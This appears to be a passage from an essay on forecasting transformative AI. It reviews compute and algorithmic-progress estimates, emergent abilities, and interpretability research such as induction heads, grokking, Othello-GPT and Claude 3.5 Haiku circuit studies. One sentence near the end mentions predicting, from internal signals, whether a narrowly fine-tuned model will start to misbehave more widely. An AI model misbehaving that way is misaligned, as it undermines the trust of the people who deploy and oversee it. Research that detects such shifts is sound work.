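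One prediction from Erdil's approach has held up fairly well. He expected AI to automate scientific reasoning sooner than perception and movement, because evolution had much less time to give people efficient algorithms for science. Economists had treated a job's need for scientific skill as protection against automation. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Someone extrapolating from the benchmarks of early 2025 might have predicted this too, since language models were already improving quickly at mathematics, so robotics would be a better test of the two methods.

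### What narrower estimates would settle

Measuring compute growth more precisely would hardly improve a timeline forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for algorithmic progress (twofold to fiftyfold) is about eight times as wide as the interval for compute (fourfold to sixfold). If the two errors are independent, knowing past compute growth exactly would narrow the range for effective compute by about 1%. Future compute growth is more uncertain, but forecasters can already estimate the next two years reasonably well from chip production and construction plans.

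Algorithmic progress is a better target for refinement. If researchers could narrow the estimate to between fivefold and twentyfold, the projected time to cross four orders of magnitude would narrow from 1.7–4.0 years to 2.0–2.9 years. The newsletter post proposes removing innovations one at a time from much larger models and estimating how fast training after pretraining is improving. Experiments at larger scales would also show whether algorithmic progress would slow if growth in compute slowed. Developers could answer some of these questions by publishing figures they already have.

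Much of the uncertainty is about the size of the remaining gap. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve tenfold each year, Davidson's gap of one to eight orders of magnitude takes between seven months and 4.7 years to cross. All the uncertainty about algorithmic progress produces a narrower range. Forecasters who use capability trends face the same problem when they choose a threshold.

Measured trends provide some evidence about s, the chance that current methods suffice, but only slowly. Suppose a forecaster starts with s at 50% and thinks that, if current methods fail, progress is equally likely to stop anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. At 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, a year of uninterrupted progress raises s to only about 55%. Reaching 90% takes more than five years, and by then transformative AI might already have arrived.

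## Experiments on foreseeing sudden gains in ability

A trend in average capability doesn't establish when a particular ability will arrive. Models may fail at a task at every size developers have tried and then succeed at the next size up. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

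A forecaster would therefore like to find something that changes before a model's outputs do. Researchers have looked for such a signal inside small networks, usually by following one network through its training. This is easier than the forecaster's problem, because a warning halfway through a training run doesn't show what a much larger model will do. But if researchers can't get even that much warning from a network's internals, it would be surprising if they could use internals to predict, years ahead, when an ability will appear.

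### The induction circuit

The best-studied sudden gain in language models is the formation of the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose the input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the final "cat", the second head attends to the position with that record, which is "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This works even for repeated strings of random tokens, so the network isn't just reproducing common phrases.

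For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning, how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text, by comparing its loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4. Nearly all of this growth happened between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and the gap then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the loss curve also had a small bump. One-layer models, in which one head can't build on another, developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

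The change also made some predictions worse. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token. One-layer models then gained in-context learning and deeper models gained it earlier, as expected if induction heads were responsible. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads after training also removed almost all of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and the team had just 15 snapshots of each model.

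This result is disappointing as an early warning because, as Charbel-Raphaël pointed out, the heads did not appear before the ability did. The change of architecture is more encouraging because the team used its knowledge of the circuit to predict how a new design would behave. However, the team predicted only the direction of the shift, and the ability was already well known.

Finer measurements might give some warning of sudden gains. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer's loss on an artificial task fell suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed. But Barez and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments like this one, many heads develop the behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces the sharp change.

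In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how long an induction head takes to emerge in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. Within those three, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length (the amount of text the network reads at once), so doubling the context length should quadruple that time.

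This is close to the kind of law Nanda hoped interpretability would find, because it predicts when the loss will fall in a network that nobody has trained. However, it covers one known circuit in a setting that the team simplified to make the proof possible. Researchers could have found the same relationship without studying the network's internals, by training several networks with different context lengths and noting when the loss fell.

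### Progress behind a flat curve

When a network's accuracy has been stuck at chance for a long time, the accuracy doesn't show whether the network is making progress. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied this problem with a puzzle called sparse parity. The network sees a string of, say, 50 random bits and must predict whether the number of ones among three of them is odd or even, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess that gets only two of the three bits right does no better than chance.

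Networks of many designs solved the puzzle, and nearly all of them performed at chance for a long time before improving rapidly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once. This is evidence against a blind search that eventually gets lucky, because such a search would sometimes succeed early, since its first guess is as likely to be right as any later one.

Barak and colleagues explain that the relevant bits leave a faint trace in the gradient, the signal that determines how training adjusts each weight. Training gradually amplifies this trace, but accuracy doesn't improve until the trace is large. For one idealised design, they proved that almost all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

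Barak and colleagues also found that this progress shows up in the largest distance that any weight has moved since training began. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on meaningless labels. Anyone could compute it during training without knowing which three bits matter. It can show that the network is learning something, but not which ability it is learning or how far the weights must move before accuracy rises. They offered it as evidence about how training works and didn't use it to predict a jump.

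Extrapolating from behaviour can also fail on this puzzle. On small versions, the number of training steps needed grew as a power of the number of bits, so a forecaster could measure a few small puzzles and estimate the steps needed for a large one. But the exponent was higher on larger versions, so the forecaster would have predicted the jump in ability too early.

### Grokking and measures built from a known circuit

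Researchers have tracked a hidden ability in most detail in grokking, the late jump from memorising examples to generalising. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

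They then worked out what the finished network was doing. It turns each input a into an angle, 2πka/113, for several whole numbers k. It combines the angles for a and b using trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For any single frequency k, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores well on all five. Removing any of these frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

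Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only those frequencies in the output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when they remove only those frequencies. Removing them raises the loss a great deal if the network is relying on the circuit, but hardly at all if it is relying on memorised answers.

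These measures split training into three phases. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its examples. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. After that, weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped. So the circuit had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped.

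This shows that a network can be acquiring an ability while its outputs give no sign of it. It isn't a forecast, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network and then went back to the earlier snapshots. Someone watching during training wouldn't have known which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

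They also tracked two quantities that don't depend on those five frequencies. One measured how far the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, and it rose sharply only in the last phase, too late to be much use as a warning. The other was the sum of the squared weights, which fell smoothly during the plateau. An observer could have seen that fall at the time, but weight decay pushes the sum down anyway once a network has fitted its training examples, so the fall alone would have been a poor reason to expect a new ability.

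Their account of grokking did help others make predictions. Barez and colleagues describe work by Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. From this they predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if they trained it further on too little data, and that some amounts of data would produce only partial generalisation. Experiments confirmed both predictions. This is a fair answer to Charbel-Raphaël's charge that interpretability only explains what people have already observed, although the predictions concerned small networks and simple tasks.

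Language models train on far larger datasets than the small networks used to study grokking, and they pass over the data far fewer times. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay in generalizing disappeared even in their own small network when they gave it enough data. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

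### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

A language model's loss falls smoothly, which is odd if networks gain abilities suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns many separate skills, called quanta, and that it learns each one all at once. The loss would look smooth because it is an average over a very large number of these skills.

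The argument starts by ranking the skills by how often they help to predict a token. Suppose the k-th skill helps with frequency

p(k) ∝ k^(−(a+1))

where a is a positive constant. Suppose too that each token depends on at most one skill, that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is useful, and that networks learn the most useful skills first. After a network has learned n skills, all its avoidable error comes from the skills after the n-th:

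error left ∝ Σ k^(−(a+1)) for k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(a+1)) dk = n^(−a) / a

The error therefore falls as n^(−a), a power law like the ones researchers observe. If a is 0.5, doubling a network's number of skills reduces its remaining error to 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, of its previous value. Doubling the number again reduces the error to half its original value.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills, n, grows in proportion to the size of the network. The error therefore falls as the same power of size as it does of n. For data, they assume that a network must train on a fixed number of examples that use a skill to learn it. With D examples, n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the error falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). If a is 0.5, doubling the data reduces the error to about 79% of its previous value.

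In this model, too, the loss curve does not help predict when a network will learn a particular skill, because each new skill removes only a fraction a/n of the remaining error. For a network with 10,000 skills and a = 0.5, that fraction is 0.005%, and it would be almost the same whichever skill came next.

But Michaud and colleagues point out that a forecaster could use the model to predict when a skill will appear, by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If the skill helps a tenth as often as one that networks already have, they should need about ten times as much data to learn it. Under the previous section's rule that compute grows with the square of the data, this means a hundred times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes just under three years. A forecaster who misjudges the frequency by a factor of ten will therefore be wrong by about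 three years, before allowing for better algorithms.

Researchers can estimate how often a simple skill, such as continuing a numbered list, helps to predict the next word on a web page. Estimating this for the ability to run a research project is much harder. Developers can also change these frequencies by choosing different data, and in reinforcement learning they directly decide how often a model practises each kind of task.

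The evidence for the model is good on artificial data and weak on real text. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 parity puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Because the researchers had designed the data to have this structure, the result shows only that the mechanism can work.

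Michaud and colleagues then tested several language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.4 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size reduced its loss by about 6%. For some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, and they acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights mattered for predicting them. Many groups corresponded to recognisable skills, and group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. The scaling curve had implied 1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this agreement is a weak test.

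Later work has kept the power law but questioned whether networks gain skills in sudden jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the distribution of skills from more basic assumptions about data, but in its model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. If this is right, behavioural tests should detect partial ability at a skill well before a network has mastered it.

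*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. It proposes an alternative in which, with some common training methods, the time to learn the n-th skill is proportional to n instead of n^(a+1). If a is 0.5, a skill 100 times further down the list takes 1,000 times as long to learn in the original model and 100 times as long in the alternative. Both models produce smooth curves, so someone who had only the curves could easily choose the wrong model and get a very different date for when a skill will be learned.

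### Jumps that depend on how researchers score the answers

Some sudden gains may come from the scoring. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this was true of many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, its scores look like this:

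| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can improve steadily from one model to the next while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that measures such as accuracy and exact match jumped sharply, whereas the probability that models gave to the correct tokens improved smoothly and predictably with scale. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in networks for vision tasks.

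If all sudden gains were like this, forecasters would have little need to study network internals. They could measure the probability of correct answers in small models, extrapolate it, and calculate when the stricter score would rise. The forecast would still be sensitive to small errors. In the example, an error of five percentage points in the first column (90% instead of 95%) changes the second from 60% to 35%.

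Several researchers have found sudden gains that remain when performance is measured differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object to some of the smooth measures. One of them, the Brier score, penalises the difference between a model's stated probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions, so the score can improve without any gain in the ability being tested.

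Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that an ability appears once the loss reaches a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous measures. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also saw a jump when they scored two standard multiple-choice tests by probability. They add that the result people care about is often all or nothing. For example, a program that is nearly right doesn't help a customer who needs one that works.

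*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside networks. The study did this in small models and found discontinuous changes even with continuous internal measurements. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, and it means a forecaster should try a smoother score first and treat any remaining jumps as the hard cases.

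### Predicting an ability from behaviour alone

Developers can predict pretraining loss well, so knowing Du's tipping points in advance would be very useful to a forecaster. But a task's tipping point is normally visible only after some model has passed it. In two studies from 2024, researchers tried to overcome this problem without looking at network internals.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Ruan found that a few underlying measures of capability account for how these models perform, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. On this basis, several abilities that others had called emergent follow smooth S-shaped curves that can be predicted from small models. Ruan also reports that scores on simpler benchmarks, which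 involve no multi-step tasks, precisely predict how GPT-4 and similar models perform on such tasks as agents.

The GPT-4 forecast used scores on easier tests to predict the score on a hard one. To apply this method to a future model, a forecaster must first project that model's scores on the easier tests, so the method doesn't forecast a fixed number of months ahead. It works best once a few models have started to improve on the hard test. If every model still scores at chance, S-curves that rise at very different points will fit the data about equally well.

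Snell and colleagues dealt with the case where every model is still at chance. They describe performance on a task by

performance = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

where L is a model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. The aim is to find E using only models whose loss is still above it.

They found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, moves the threshold so that weaker models also rise above chance. More examples move it further. They fine-tuned on different amounts of data, D, and fitted the formula

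E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave them the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

The team tested this on four standard benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems, using training snapshots of open models with three to 13 billion parameters. The team's predictions were within 0.1 nats of every threshold, and often much closer. In the best cases, the team used models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

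If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of four in compute is about ten months of progress. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it is about six months. An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in compute. If the avoidable loss were one nat and the exponent b were 0.05, as in earlier examples, reducing the loss by 0.1 nats would take about eight times as much compute.

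Snell and colleagues tested their formula on abilities that larger models already had, so they weren't forecasting something unknown. But they fitted it only to models that lacked the ability without fine-tuning, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network before they could measure anything. The fine-tuning result is therefore stronger evidence that sudden gains can be foreseen. Although fine-tuning changes the weights, this is also a behavioural result, because the researchers looked only at scores and didn't need to explain what the weights do.

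The method needs at least a few hundred examples of the task and a quick way to score the results. Snell and colleagues also applied it to a difficult programming benchmark, to get closer to what future frontier models might do. Nobody has a comparable set of examples for months of independent research, which is closer to what timeline forecasts try to predict.

### Internal measures that need no finished circuit

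Newer work on internals has tried to avoid the main weakness of Nanda's progress measures by using quantities that researchers can compute without knowing what the network will learn. The best developed comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different settings of the parameters give the same behaviour. It is called the local learning coefficient, or λ. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is worse by no more than a small amount ε, then roughly

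V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

When λ is small, weights across a relatively large region around the network's current ones work almost as well, and the solution is simpler in the theory's terms. Researchers can estimate λ repeatedly during training and look for changes.

Barez and colleagues review studies that used this method. In 2025, Hoogland and colleagues found that λ changed in transformers at the same points as known developments, such as the formation of particular structures. The same year, Wang and colleagues estimated a version of λ for individual attention heads in a two-layer model and found a previously undocumented circuit, which handles common groups of tokens even when other tokens come between them. They didn't have to specify what kind of head they were looking for, which is an advantage over the measures from grokking. But the method takes a lot of computation, and so far researchers have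 demonstrated it only on toy models.

A measure that can find an unknown circuit might also help predict an unknown ability, but nobody has shown this. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and have not used λ to predict a transition. They say nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is also retrospective.

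Two studies suggest that changes inside a network can precede sudden gains in ability. Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025 that circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, and its performance improved rapidly afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that a language model developed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure before it improved on a test of grammar. When they suppressed those patterns, the improvement came later.

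Chen's result is less of a victory for internals than it first appears, because the attention patterns formed during a sharp drop in the model's loss. Someone who watched only the loss would have known at the same time that something had changed, though not what. An internal measure has to be compared with the best behavioural measure available, and those are improving too. In 2026, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. They found concepts that the model had learned abruptly, although the average loss gave no sign of them. (Their method also uses the directions in which the weights move, so it isn't purely behavioural.)

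Researchers have used internal signals to predict some results of fine-tuning, such as whether a model trained on narrow data will start to misbehave more widely. These predictions are about how a model will behave, and don't help forecast when a new capability will appear. On the evidence that Barez and colleagues collect, no study has yet shown that an internal measure chosen in advance revealed a gain in ability before the best behavioural measure did.

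Even if researchers could foresee a gain in ability within a single training run, forecasters would have little warning. In large models, Olsson's induction heads appeared 1–2% of the way through training, which is a day or two into a three-month run. Even an ability that appears near the end of such a run is at most three months away when the run begins. To give a longer warning, researchers would have to use measurements of small models' internals to predict when larger models will gain an ability. Snell and colleagues predicted gains in larger models by fine-tuning small ones, but none of the experiments on internals described here attempted such a prediction.

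## What studies of large trained models say about the limits of current methods

Small networks are convenient to study because researchers can set them a puzzle whose answer they already know. Forecasters care more about networks trained on large amounts of varied data, and especially about whether those networks learn general procedures or many narrow rules. A general procedure, like the method for long addition, keeps working on cases unlike those in the training data, while a narrow rule works only for a small set of cases. If networks mostly learn narrow rules, developers will have to train them on almost every kind of work they want to automate, and s, the chance that current methods suffice, should be lower. If networks mostly learn general procedures, what they learn from mathematics and code is more likely to carry over to work that nobody can score automatically.

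### A board built from local rules

Both sides of this dispute cite Othello-GPT (2022), which came up in the discussion of Charbel-Raphaël's post. It is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on lists of moves from random legal games of Othello without being given the rules or shown a board. After training, its top choice of move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

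Researchers then looked for the board in the network's activations. Non-linear probes could recover the state of each square, but linear probes, which look for a single direction, at first could not, because they had been trained to tell whether a square was black or white. When other researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a square belonged to the player about to move, the probes recovered the board with near-perfect accuracy. Editing the activations until the probes' output matched a different board also changed the network's moves, which became legal on the edited board.

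In 2024 another group traced how the network computes who holds each square, and found rules tied to particular places on the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, and for about three quarters of them the group found a single neuron, in just three of the network's layers, that detected the pattern almost perfectly. The group's best guess was that the network's algorithm is just a collection of independent heuristics, though it couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

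This is good evidence for a sceptic. Anyone who understands Othello can apply the rule for flipping pieces anywhere on the board, but the network seems to have learned it separately for each location. It also still makes errors that a short program would not.

But the transformer architecture may have forced the network to rely on local rules. A transformer passes information upwards through its layers, so once it has worked out the board after one move, the same layers can't use that result for the next move. It therefore can't update the board move by move, as a person does. One commenter on the 2024 analysis suggested that combining many uncertain clues may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do. If so, the local rules show a limit of doing everything in one pass, and a model that could write down the board after each move might not have that limit. The network was also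 very large for such a simple game, so it had room to memorise rules that a smaller one might have had to compress.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic by combining many heuristics, not by following a coherent algorithm. In their account, individual neurons recognise patterns in the numbers and promote suitable answers, and their combined effect produces the correct result. By contrast, the small network that learned modular addition by grokking used a single trigonometric method.

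In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition and several other tasks in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model that approximates Haiku's activations using 30 million features in place of its neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the output, removed the parts that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand. Because the graphs describe the replacement model, they tested their explanations by suppressing or strengthening features in Haiku itself.

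When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised addition table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The features for adding 6 and 9 are also active in text that has nothing to do with sums. In one academic citation, they help Haiku predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The features are also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Haiku adds a typical duration of about 39 minutes to a start time at minute 6.

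So Haiku uses a narrow rule in a general way. A sceptic can point out that a rough total and a last digit don't determine the middle digits of a long number. However, people memorise the same table, and we don't conclude from this that they can't do arithmetic. Some researchers think networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. If they are right, we can learn little about a network's limits from a list of its rules unless we also know how freely the network can combine them.

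### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that it does this both by working out that the state is Texas and by using a memorised association between the two cities. The features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", but there is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento.

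This is fairly strong evidence that language models do more than repeat associations from their training text. It is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, because the example has two steps and both facts are common knowledge.

The more surprising result is evidence that Haiku plans rhymes in advance. When it was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the team suppressed them, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The team also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

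A model that produces one word at a time can therefore choose a later word in advance and write towards it. This contradicts the claim that next-word prediction rules out planning, but it is weaker evidence that current methods can produce an AI that runs a project for months, because the plan covers only one line of verse. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the replacement model may have missed some plans.

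Other networks look further ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, represents future optimal moves internally rather than relying only on simple heuristics. In some positions, these representations are crucial to its choice of move. But chess has clear rules and every game has a result, so a forecaster can't assume that networks will learn to look ahead in work that has neither.

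The Haiku study also includes a rare comparison between models of different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into several languages and measured how many features were active for both versions of a text. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the increase was especially large for language pairs with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. This result fits the expectation that scale produces more general abilities. But two models are too few to show how the trend continues, and sharing the meaning of a paragraph between languages is very different from transferring skill between kinds of work.

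### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the paths of planets before anyone knew why they followed ellipses. Newton later found a law of force that explained the ellipses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer makes the same step from prediction to explanation. They trained one on simulated orbits, and it predicted the movements of planets accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet.

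A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed only a few such examples to predict forces well, but this one predicted them badly. The formula that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the choice of solar systems.

The team also used a more general test. Suppose a network has learned to track some underlying state, such as the position on an Othello board. If researchers give each state an arbitrary label and fine-tune the network on a few examples, it should do two things:

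- give the same label to different inputs that lead to the same state;
- usually give different labels to inputs that lead to different states.

A network that gives everything the same label passes the first check but fails the second. On Othello, the networks tended to generalise based on which moves were legal next, rather than on the board. So even if probes can find the board in a network's activations, the network may make little use of it when learning something new.

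Vafa and colleagues considered examining model internals for their general test but decided against it, partly because a mechanism may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. They found that models that scored better on the test also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on the same underlying state. The test may give forecasters a more direct measurement of how well abilities transfer than studying a circuit would.

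Studying the network's internals did help explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the network had a poor map of space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. After 20 billion tokens of training, the best linear fit from the network's internal codes to true positions explained only 86% of the variation. In the positions recovered by this fit, a circular orbit appeared as a set of fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate reliably from such a poor map.

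For a simpler dataset of waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map followed a formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² is the share of variation that the map explains, V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. With ten times as many bins, a network needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. This is a scaling law for something inside the network, which is what advocates of studying internals hope to find, but it doesn't extrapolate well. In larger experiments, the improvement from more data slowed markedly. For the orbit network, the formula predicts that the map leaves less than 0.01% of the variation unexplained, but the actual figure was 14%.

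The team then changed the training. It gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the earlier positions so that the network became less sensitive to its own small errors. The network now fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, the team restricted how far back the network could look. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

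where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The next position therefore depends only on the last two and on the force. A network with a long history can fit a curve to it and continue the curve. When the team limited the network to the recent past, it developed internal representations of the force.

An optimist will conclude that a standard transformer could already learn the law and needed only modest changes to its training. A sceptic will answer that the researchers knew the law beforehand, so they knew a short history would be enough. Scientists studying something unknown wouldn't know which restriction to impose. Limiting a language model to a short history would also be a poor choice, because the earlier parts of a long document matter.

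The two networks are also relevant to whether a finding about one model applies to others. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that if similar networks did not form similar circuits, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure". These two networks were of the same kind and trained on the same kind of orbits, but which method each learned depended on how far back its input went.

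### Shortcomings that later models overcame

A weakness inside one model is not necessarily a limit of the whole approach, since several such weaknesses have not lasted. Earlier work cited by Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of planning in small language models and only tentative signs of it in larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues then found that Haiku plans its rhymes. A forecaster who had taken the result from small models as a limit of next-word prediction would have been wrong.

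Two-step recall is a better example because researchers had identified a mechanism behind the failures. Other studies cited in the Haiku paper found that models sometimes get such questions wrong because they complete the first step too late. By the time the network has worked out "Texas", the remaining layers can no longer look up the capital, which limits what the network can do in a single pass. But if the model writes "Texas" before it answers, the second step starts again from the first layer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps like this, and they have improved much faster than other models on Epoch AI's index, so the single-pass limit would have been a bad basis for a forecast.

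The arithmetic result could also have misled forecasters. By 2026, some mathematicians were crediting AI with substantial contributions to their research. Someone who read in 2024 that language models add numbers with a collection of heuristics might have expected them to be of little use in mathematics for a long time.

None of this shows that later models stopped relying on heuristics. They may just have more of them, and benchmark scores can't show which is true. A sceptic could accept all the recent progress and still expect it to be uneven, with rapid gains where developers can provide plenty of practice and slow gains elsewhere. Leading models have failed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which fits this view but also fits the view that models are improving generally and haven't yet reached an employee's standard.

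### Whether these findings have changed a forecast

Few forecasters, if any, seem to have changed a published date because of these studies. In Cotra's model, the studies would most naturally affect the 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough, but she chose that figure before any of this work existed. Amodei, who runs the company that traced Haiku's circuits, comes closest to combining the two subjects in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He describes the rhyme planning and the Dallas example with enthusiasm, and he thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. But he takes that date from his earlier writing and doesn't base it on anything researchers have found inside a model.

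This may be reasonable, because such findings should have little effect on the forecast of someone who already expects current methods to work. In the invented example from earlier sections, the forecast is 60% if current methods suffice and 10% if they don't. Suppose a finding about planning is twice as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. It raises the forecast from 35% to about 43% for a forecaster who starts with s at 50%, but only from 55% to about 57% for one who starts at 90%.

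An equally strong finding against current methods would lower the second forecaster's estimate by about four points. Forecasters who predict early dates should therefore be more interested in evidence of what networks cannot do, which today's methods of studying networks are worst at providing.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their replacement model reproduces Haiku's activations imperfectly, so they fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also take Haiku's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

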